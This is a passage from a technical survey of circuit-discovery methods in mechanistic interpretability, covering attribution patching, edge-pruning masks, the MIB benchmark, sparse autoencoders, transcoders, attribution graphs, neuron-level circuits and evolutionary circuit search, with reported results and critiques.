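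EAP-IG can use KL divergence because its gradient is generally not zero between the two inputs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls this an advantage, since researchers usually judge the finished circuit by KL divergence too. However, when a circuit found this way scores well on KL divergence, that is partly because the search selected for it.

Other corrections replace the gradient or add a term to it. Relevance patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes alongside EAP-IG, replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves total attribution from one layer to the next, and it needs only one backward pass. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which can help where the score curves gradually. A second-order correction computed at the clean activation doesn't help in the example above, because the second derivative at a = 3 is also zero.

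### Learned masks

EAP scores each edge as if all the others stayed intact, and ACDC makes each decision in turn without going back. A learned mask lets the search adjust all the edges together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, freeze the model's weights and give each edge from component j to component i a number z_ji between 0 and 1. Component i then receives the sum of

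z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j

over all earlier components j, where y_j is the clean output and ỹ_j the corrupted one. At z = 1 the edge is intact, and at z = 0 it carries only corrupted information. Training looks for the mask that solves

minimise D_KL(full model ‖ circuit), with at least a chosen share of edges removed.

Gradient descent needs values that can change smoothly, but the final circuit needs a yes or no for each edge. A Gumbel-sigmoid mask reconciles the two by adding random noise during training:

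s = σ((log α + log[u / (1 − u)]) / β),

where σ is the sigmoid function, u is a random number between 0 and 1, α is the trainable parameter for the edge and β is a temperature. A low temperature pushes most samples close to 0 or 1, while s still changes smoothly with α. Edge Pruning uses a close relative, the hard concrete distribution. It stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off whatever lies outside 0 and 1, so that many samples are exactly 0 or exactly 1. After training, the analyst keeps the edges whose mask is above a cutoff such as 0.5.

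Without a penalty, the best mask would keep the whole model. The simplest penalty adds λ Σ z to the loss, so that each open edge has a price. Bhaskar and colleagues instead use

λ₁(t − r) + λ₂(t − r)²,

where r is the share of edges removed so far and t is a target that rises during training. They adjust λ₁ and λ₂ by gradient ascent, which increases the pressure while r is below the target. They also found that edge masks alone had difficulty reaching high sparsity, so they added a mask for each node that can remove all its outgoing edges at once.

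Each training step needs a forward and a backward pass. The method uses more memory than ordinary pruning because every component reads its own mixture of earlier outputs. The next table gives their results for IOI with 30 templates in GPT-2 small, with 96.6% of edges removed. The runs used one H100 GPU. KL is the divergence from the full model on held-out sentences.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time (seconds) | KL, 100,000 examples | Time (seconds) |
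|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 | 3.78 | 12,260 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 | 0.20 | 3,042 |

Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed. A model that guessed between the two names would diverge by about 0.69, so at this sparsity the ACDC circuit was worse than guessing. The three methods were much closer on easier tasks, with one template or only "he" and "she" to choose between. The comparison leaves out EAP-IG, and it somewhat favours Edge Pruning because that method trains on the quantity the table reports.

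Bhaskar and colleagues also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges, using 32 H100 GPUs. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". They found one circuit for prompts with an instruction and another for prompts with worked examples.

| Prompt | Edges in circuit | Circuit's accuracy | Full model's accuracy | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
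| Instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 82.00% | 90.00% |
| Worked examples | 1,464 | 87.25% | 89.25% | 91.25% |

The accuracies are close, but each circuit's answer differs from the model's on about a tenth of the prompts. The circuits share 653 edges, and these edges alone reach 72.5% accuracy on the instruction prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

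Optimising many mask values at once can fit a circuit that the model doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by searching networks whose learned weights they had reset. Subnetwork probing, an earlier mask method, could improve its score even on these networks, especially when it replaced activations with zeros. All the methods still did much better on the trained networks, so their results depended at least partly on what the networks had learned.

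### Contextual decomposition, positions and hybrids

Contextual decomposition ranks components without patches or gradients. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) splits a head's output into a relevant part β, its deviation from the dataset average, and an irrelevant part γ, the average itself. Fixed rules carry both parts forward through the network, and the method measures the size of β relative to γ at the target. The search starts from the output, picks the heads most relevant to it, makes those heads the new targets and repeats. The method took seconds where ACDC often took hours, and it recovered the heads of the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits with an average AUC of 97%. It also found the negative heads, because its measure ignores the sign of a contribution. The two parts always add up to the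 true activation, but the division between them is partly a convention. For example, when attention multiplies a relevant quantity by an irrelevant one, the rules count the product as irrelevant. Hsu and colleagues searched only among attention heads and left all MLPs intact, and the hand-made circuits still outperformed theirs at the same size.

The methods above usually treat an edge as present at every token position or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) points out two resulting errors. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can have a total score near zero, and an edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. When Haklay and colleagues corrected for cancellation in IOI, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges changed, compared with 3.9% between different samples of the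 data. Their method scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the links between positions, by corrupting one query, key or value, recomputing the head's output and multiplying the change by the gradient. On greater-than, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than the ordinary ones and were about as faithful. For prompts of different lengths, the method groups tokens into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. A language model can write these labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels. The choice of spans is still an assumption about how the model divides up a sentence.

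Hybrid methods use a fast search to prepare for a slower one, or combine several rankings. Syed and colleagues ran EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which recovered the docstring circuit better than EAP alone. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes newer combinations from a public competition. Mondorf's team averaged the scores of EAP and both versions of EAP-IG, used EAP-IG scores as starting values for Edge Pruning, and averaged all four results in a "hybrid ensemble". Nikankin's team used EAP-IG scores but selected edges differently. They discarded edges whose scores changed sign when they resampled the data, reserved part of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and chose the final set by integer linear programming. The sign changes are one symptom of a wider instability in these methods. Brunello's team scored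 whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Results from different papers are hard to compare, because each uses its own tasks, corruptions and measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to standardise them. Its circuit track has four tasks:

- IOI.
- Addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits.
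- Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt.
- ARC, a set of school science questions in an easy and a challenge version.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model performs that task well, so GPT-2 small is included only on IOI.

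A method supplies an importance score for every edge, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from them, starting with 0.1% of the edges. For each circuit C it computes

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m is the logit difference between the clean prompt's answer and the corrupted prompt's answer, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Two measures then summarise f over all circuit sizes, with k for the share of edges kept:

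CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1.

The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits match the model at every size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task better, and a circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1. Leaving out negative heads can raise the CPR above 1, so a high CPR does not show that a circuit is faithful to the model. For example, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2.

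Both measures give little weight to small circuits because they weight all values of k from 0 to 1 equally. If a method's circuits reproduced none of the model's behaviour with up to 1% of the edges and matched it perfectly from 2% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.015. In GPT-2 small, 1% is 325 edges, nearly five times as many as ACDC kept for greater-than. So a CMD close to zero doesn't show that a method finds circuits small enough for a person to study.

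In Mueller and colleagues' tests, EAP-IG-inputs did best on average. EAP-IG-activations and a mask method called uniform gradient sampling had similar CMD scores but took more time or memory. Ranking whole nodes did badly on CMD because keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing edges. Surprisingly, actually patching every edge didn't reliably beat the approximations. It had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is so slow, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

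They also included a small model they had trained to implement a known circuit. On that model, EAP with mean ablation separated true from false edges better than EAP-IG-inputs did (AUC 0.78 versus 0.71), although it had a worse CMD on all but one of the other tests. This is a first hint that faithfulness can rank methods wrongly, though it comes from a single model.

The 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task opened the benchmark to outside teams, and three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. The next table shows the best scores, including baselines, on hidden test data. The scores are from November 2025, and the leaderboard stayed open after that. Random circuits have a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75.

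| Task | Model | Lowest CMD | Highest CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.02 (averaged EAP scores; Nikankin; Brunello) | 2.43 (hybrid ensemble) |
| IOI | Qwen-2.5 | 0.01 (EAP-IG-activations; Nikankin) | 1.88 (averaged EAP scores; hybrid ensemble) |
| IOI | Gemma-2 | 0.03 (EAP-IG-activations) | 3.20 (EAP-IG-inputs) |
| IOI | Llama-3.1 | 0.01 (EAP; both EAP-IG versions; Nikankin) | 2.39 (Nikankin) |
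| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 | 0.00 (both EAP-IG versions) | 1.04 (Nikankin) |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 | 0.04 (hybrid ensemble) | 1.19 (hybrid ensemble) |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 | 0.06 (EAP-IG-inputs) | 1.71 (integrated gradients on nodes) |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1 | 0.09 (EAP) | 1.87 (integrated gradients on nodes) |
| ARC easy | Gemma-2 | 0.03 (Nikankin) | 1.70 (EAP-IG-activations) |
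| ARC easy | Llama-3.1 | 0.11 (EAP; EAP-IG-inputs) | 1.04 (EAP-IG-inputs) |
| ARC challenge | Llama-3.1 | 0.18 (EAP) | 0.98 (EAP-IG-inputs) |

Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and the best method depends on the measure. Nikankin's team did especially well on CMD, and the hybrid ensemble did especially well on CPR. Many differences are only 0.01 or 0.02, and the teams left many of the harder cases blank, including all of ARC challenge. Some methods also did well on one model but worse on another. Brunello's path scores had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, and Nikankin's method, strong almost everywhere else, had a CMD of 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama-3.1. The shared task didn't measure running time, so a small lead may be the result of much more computation.

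### What the searches optimise

ACDC, attribution patching and learned masks all select edges by how a behaviour score changes, or is predicted to change, when those edges carry corrupted values. Contextual decomposition ranks heads differently but uses the score to discard heads and decide when to stop. Evolutionary searches and searches that learn from a reward also rely on a behaviour score. For example, *MechRL* (2026) trains a policy to remove edges from GPT-2 small while keeping faithfulness high.

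These methods therefore most directly support claims about influence and sufficiency. A high attribution score estimates influence, which a real patch can confirm. Low divergence for the finished subgraph is evidence that it is sufficient for the prompts and type of corruption tested. ACDC and learned masks measure the subgraph as they build it, but EAP scores edges separately, so its circuit must be tested as a whole before it can be called sufficient.

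An edge's score doesn't identify the variable the edge carries, and neither does a circuit's faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues treat the search for variables as a separate problem, with its own track in the benchmark and its own test based on interchange interventions.

Analysts still have to do much of the interpretation themselves. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to turn a circuit into an explanation people can understand. Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of their CodeLlama-13B circuits by hand, and formed a conjecture about what that region does.

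## Circuits built from learned features or single neurons

Circuits are hard to interpret partly because their nodes are large. A head or an MLP layer can take part in many computations, so a circuit of whole components does not show what each one contributes to the task. In the greater-than circuit, for example, ten neurons in one MLP roughly produce the cutoff by themselves. Researchers have therefore looked for smaller nodes. Many train a second network to split the model's activations into features, and in 2026 several groups returned to using the model's own neurons.

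### Superposition and interference

An MLP neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the residual stream. Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to inputs with nothing obvious in common, which makes them less natural nodes than they look. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

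The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some features' directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up part of the others, an effect called interference. If three features lie in a plane 120 degrees apart and only the first is active, with a value of 1, reading either of the others gives −0.5 instead of 0.

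A network can tolerate this if features are rarely active and a nonlinear step removes small errors. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, would remove the −0.5. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

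Overlap also distorts the connections between features. Researchers calculate a connection by comparing the direction one feature writes to with the direction another reads from. When directions overlap, the result is rarely zero, even for two unrelated features. These spurious connections, known as interference weights, make a map of all the connections in a model hard to read. Tracing only the features that are active on one prompt removes many interference weights, but the resulting circuit describes only that prompt.

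### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c) and x̂ = W_dec f + b.

The vector f holds the feature activations, each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and b and c are learned offsets. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i.

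The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. The error term, ε = x − x̂, is the part of x that the reconstruction misses.

An SAE describes an activation without describing how the model computed it. A transcoder takes an MLP's input instead and predicts its output, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With f_k for the features that read at layer k, the predicted output of the MLP in layer l is, apart from offsets,

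m̂_l = Σ W_dec(k→l) f_k, summed over k = 1 to l.

| Node | Reads | Reproduces | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | An activation at one point | Part of the same activation | Reconstruction error |
| Transcoder feature | The input of one MLP | Part of that MLP's output | Error in that output |
| Cross-layer transcoder feature | The input of one MLP | Part of the outputs of that MLP and all later ones | Error at every layer |
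| MLP neuron | The input of its MLP | Its exact share of the output | Nothing |

A feature with a clear description isn't necessarily one that the model uses. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment with SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. On several standard evaluations, these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits in 2024. One of their benchmarks is subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", and the corrupted prompt changes "athlete" to "athletes". The method has four steps:

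1. Write each activation as x̂ + ε. The sum is exact, so the model's output doesn't change, but the features and the error term are now separate nodes.
2. Estimate each node's effect on the logit difference with integrated gradients.
3. Keep the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, and estimate the effects they have on one another to get the edges.
4. Set all other nodes to their dataset averages and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

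Researchers also run the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. If the circuit contains everything the behaviour uses, the score should fall to that of a model with every node ablated. Papers in this area call this test completeness, although it is much weaker than the test of every subset that Wang and colleagues defined.

Error terms can also pass the threshold. A circuit that includes them may be faithful partly because of these terms, which nobody can interpret, so its faithfulness may overstate how much of the behaviour the named features explain.

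Even the named features can explain little. Researchers replicating the method in GPT-2 small used a variant that needs no corrupted prompts, and examined the most influential feature for each of five prompts. Only two of these features clearly pointed to the model's prediction. One was a feature for closing brackets after "Copyright (C". For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature favoured various surnames of people called Michael. The features feeding into the two clear features mostly had no clear meaning themselves. The sample was small, but the researchers had hoped for a readable algorithm and found none. They concluded that dictionaries fitted to one layer at a time probably can't be chained into a full explanation, and that dictionaries spanning layers might do better.

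### Attribution graphs

Anthropic published such a method in 2025, in *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. An attribution graph traces one prompt through a model whose MLPs have been replaced by a cross-layer transcoder. The procedure is:

1. Train the transcoder on a large body of text.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, storing its attention weights and the factors by which it normalises activations.
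3. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder. At every layer and position, add the error term that makes up the difference from the real MLP output.
4. Keep the stored attention weights and normalisation factors fixed. Between one feature's output and another's input, all the remaining operations are then linear.
5. Calculate each edge as the source feature's activation times the weight of its connection to the target, summed over all the linear routes between them.
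6. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.
7. Label the remaining features from texts that activate them, group similar ones, and test the proposed steps by changing those features in the original model.

If a source feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a target has a weight of 0.5, the edge contributes 2 to the target's input. The contributions of all the edges into a feature, plus a constant, add up to exactly its input before the ReLU. Patching effects don't necessarily add up in this way.

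The error terms guarantee that the replacement model's output is identical to the original's on this prompt, so evidence that the graph is right has to come from the interventions in the last step, not from this match.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes a graph in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and put in California features from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence about the features' role, which is to represent the state in question, and about one step of an algorithm, in which later computation uses that state to find a capital. The graph also has a direct path from Dallas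 to Austin, so the two-step account isn't the whole computation.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the same task in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct without a transcoder. They also found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step, which map a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Because they studied a different model, their result doesn't confirm Anthropic's graph, but it does make the intermediate step less likely to be only a product of the transcoder.

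### Error terms and frozen attention

Transcoders leave much of the computation unexplained. Anthropic's researchers reported that their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, used without error terms, predicted the same next token as the original model about half the time. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features for GPT-2 small. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for it, which is consistent with Anthropic's results.

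In a graph, error terms appear as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops there. Errors compound along a path. If 20% of the input at each of three successive steps comes from error terms, the graph accounts for only 0.8³, or 51%, of the path. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, so its published examples come from the cases where the method worked.

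Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. For IOI, a graph could show that a name mover copied "Mary" to the output, but not that the S-inhibition heads had steered its attention to that name.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a preliminary study of a behaviour that depends on this missing part. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but when each question followed a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The researchers traced the drop to attention. Harm-detecting features at the attended positions interact with a refusal feature at the attending position, and together they reduce attention to the correct answer. Steering against the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. This shows that the feature strongly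 influences the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed route through attention, because the feature could also affect the answer in other ways.

Some researchers are trying to include attention in the graph. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) aims to replace all of GPT-2 with transcoders, using separate ones for queries and keys, for values, and for MLPs. The query and key transcoders describe each token with roughly 10 to 20 active features and are meant to reproduce every head's attention pattern. Researchers can then study which features cause a head to attend to a token, but the additional approximations introduce more sources of error.

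### Whether the substitute computes as the model does

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately but compute it in a different way. Critics argue that training rewards this mismatch in cross-layer transcoders. For example, a model might turn "Dallas" into "Texas" in one layer and "Texas" into "Austin" in the next. A faithful substitute needs two active features, one for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both outputs with a single Dallas feature that writes "Texas" to the first layer and "Austin" to the second. This is equally accurate and has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it even though it skips the intermediate step.

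If an experimenter replaced "Texas" with "California" between the layers, the model would switch to "Sacramento", whereas the single-feature substitute would still write "Austin". An ordinary transcoder can't take this shortcut, because each of its features writes to only one layer. In Anthropic's real example, the Texas features appeared in the graph and the swap changed the model's answer, so the cross-layer transcoder had not removed the step. But the direct path from Dallas to Austin could belong to the model or be a shortcut that the transcoder learned.

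Interventions in the original model are a good defence of the method. If changing a group of features there has the predicted effect, the substitute's training can't explain the result. However, interventions support only the links that researchers test, and a graph usually has many more. Writing across layers also makes the graph shorter and easier to read, because when several layers in a row strengthen the same signal, a cross-layer transcoder can represent them as one feature.

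Goodfire compared a transcoder with a mechanism that researchers had already studied by hand, the greater-than circuit. They built an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and collected the 16 most influential features for each of the ten likeliest endings. Then they varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and measured which endings each feature promoted. Some features did favour later years, but the overall picture was less tidy than the one Hanna and colleagues had found in the neurons:

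- The feature with the most influence on the ending "18" promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even after a starting year of 90.
- Another feature affected the output only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison.
- A third, ranked 14th of 137, favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs.
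- A fourth promoted even endings after odd starting years. In ordinary text it was active before the second half of contrasting pairs, as in "pros and cons".

Goodfire still regard the result as a success for transcoders, because the method found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study. They suggest that choosing features from a single prompt included irrelevant ones, and that averaging over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. They also warn that they measured what each feature promotes in isolation, using a method developed for ordinary transformer components, which write one vector each, whereas these features write one per layer. These explanations are reasonable, but Goodfire didn't test them. They also didn't ablate the features in GPT-2, so their results don't show whether the special cases come from the model or the transcoder.

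### The return to neurons

Circuits built from neurons need no error terms, because the neurons' contributions add up to the MLP's exact output, apart from any constant offset. Researchers had set neurons aside because these circuits seemed to need far more nodes than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues attribute much of this difference to two choices in earlier comparisons.

One approach was to treat the coordinates of an MLP's output vector as its neurons, but each coordinate mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. Before this mixing, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which favours aligning meaningful quantities with individual neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations before the mixing made circuits for subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller.

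The second was the use of integrated gradients, which Arora and colleagues replaced with relevance patching. This method treats the model as linear during the backward pass. It fixes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the gate that scales each neuron's input, and halves the gradient where two varying quantities are multiplied. It took one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons then gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with SAE features. Further tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the conclusion.

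The 200 neurons were selected on 300 sentence pairs for each of four kinds of sentence and tested on 40 others. The original model did all the computation in the test. However, the task is simple and all the sentences come from templates. The ablations replaced only neurons and left the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons aren't a complete mechanism for agreement.

Three studies from late 2026 go further and argue that neurons are readable as well as sparse. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for Goodfire. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's firings by the upstream neurons that caused them and the downstream neurons that used them,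 and found that most neurons had a single or dominant function. Research agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was removed, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could at best repair.

In the sparsity result, the weakest activations differ between forward passes, so a neuron that is irrelevant to one prompt can be essential to another. The result therefore doesn't mean that a fixed 7.8% of the neurons is enough to run the model. A small average rise in loss could also hide large effects on rare behaviours.

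*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, looks at what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on text about the Gospel writer John. In both cases it adds "John" to the output. An automated description based on when the neuron fires doesn't include the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

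They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact, so readable nodes don't guarantee a small circuit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that, in practical tests, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

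In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped discover the circuit in *Zoom In* that seemed to show a car feature spreading into unrelated dog neurons, but now argues that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after the model was updated with newer architectural improvements, with no change in its size or training data. Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to neurons gradually extending what they detect. One neuron, for instance, first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

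A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata concedes that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. For example, treating "boat" and "Titanic" as one subject makes a neuron look more specialised than treating them as two.

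Critics also question the choice of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory of a model should predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks which documents Goodfire used. It suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

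Clean neurons wouldn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, and they all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. Connections between neurons in different layers can therefore still include interference. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. Such neurons also arise when a network stores features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons.

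### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal that attribution graphs served. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Full understanding has proved difficult to reach, and the team now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

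Lindsey also gives reasons that have little to do with whether circuits work. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so relying on what they write is riskier, and incidents of unwanted behaviour have created a need to investigate their causes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately useful work.

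Anthropic has found it easier to translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description can reveal information in the activation, such as that the model suspects it is being tested, without identifying the components that produced or used that information. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful explanations. Anthropic already bases monitors on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

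## Searching with nothing but a behaviour score

A behavioural search tries interventions on a running model and uses only the resulting behaviour scores to decide what to try next. It computes no gradients and doesn't read the weights. Researchers use it to find circuits and to find interventions that make a model behave as they want.

A behavioural search still needs access to the inside of the model because every trial changes activations, which nobody can do through an ordinary chat window. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) distinguishes researchers who see only prompts and generated text from those who can also read and change the activations at a chosen layer. Engineers call behavioural search black-box optimisation because it ignores how an intervention produces its score.

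### The search loop

In pseudocode, the general procedure is:

```
history = empty list
repeat until the budget runs out:
    z = propose(history)              # which activations to change, and how
    outputs = run model on search prompts with intervention z
    s = score(outputs)
    add (z, s) to history
best = the z in history with the best score
report the score of best on held-out prompts
```

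ACDC fits this description, since it proposes edges in a fixed order and reads only the score. Attribution patching and learned masks don't, because they need gradients. A designer has to fix five parts of the loop:

- The space of interventions. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose which of n heads to keep, so designers often shrink the space first. *K-MSHC* (2025) ablates windows of neighbouring layers, picks out the layers where this does the most damage, and then samples subsets of heads from those layers only.
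- The score. Any number computed from the outputs will do, including one without a gradient, such as whether a whole answer is correct. Many designs add a penalty for the size of the circuit.
- The proposal rule. It can be a fixed order, as in ACDC, or a method that learns from earlier scores.
- The budget, which is the number of trials.
- The held-out test. The best of thousands of trials probably owes some of its score to luck, so its score on the search prompts is too optimistic.

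### PATCHES

Symbolic regression is the task of finding a formula that fits a table of numbers. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) developed an evolutionary search called PATCHES to study how a transformer does this. The transformer has an encoder that reads the numbers and a decoder that writes the formula one symbol at a time. For each of eight operators, such as addition and sine, they looked for the part of the encoder that leads the decoder to write that operator. They searched with 100 equations per operator and tested the results on 400 others. All of these equations contain the operator, and the model can reconstruct them.

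The encoder has roughly 117 heads and MLPs, which makes about 10³⁵ possible circuits. PATCHES explores them with a standard algorithm, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES):

1. Draw 40 candidates from a Gaussian distribution. A candidate has one number between 0 and 1 for each component, and any component whose number is above 0.5 is outside the circuit.
2. Patch the components outside the circuit, run the model and compute each candidate's fitness.
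3. Move the mean of the distribution towards the best candidates. Adjust its covariance too, so that components whose numbers varied together in good candidates also vary together in new ones.
4. Repeat for 250 generations, or 10,000 candidates in all.
5. Try to remove the remaining components one at a time. This rarely made a circuit smaller.

The algorithm minimises

F(C) = |C| + 100 Σ max(0, T_i − S_i(C)),

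where |C| is the number of components in the circuit, S_i is a measure of performance and T_i is the threshold for that measure. Falling 0.01 short of a threshold costs as much as one extra component, and exceeding the threshold earns nothing.

Van Breda and Acar compared two kinds of score, the operator's normalised logit and accuracy, meaning how often the operator was among the decoder's top one, two or three choices. They also compared ways of patching the components outside the circuit. Mean patching used averages over 1,000 training equations, and resample patching used activations from equations with a different operator in the same place.

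Each circuit had to pass three tests. It had to score within 10 percentage points of the full model. The model without the circuit had to score 25% or less. Removing any one component had to leave the circuit's score at least 10 points below the full model's. Of the 28 circuits found, 13 passed all three tests.

| Patch for components outside the circuit | Search scored by accuracy | Search scored by logit |
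|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 6 of 6 passed | 5 of 6 passed |
| Resampled, average over other operators | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Resampled, one related operator | 0 of 4 | not tried |

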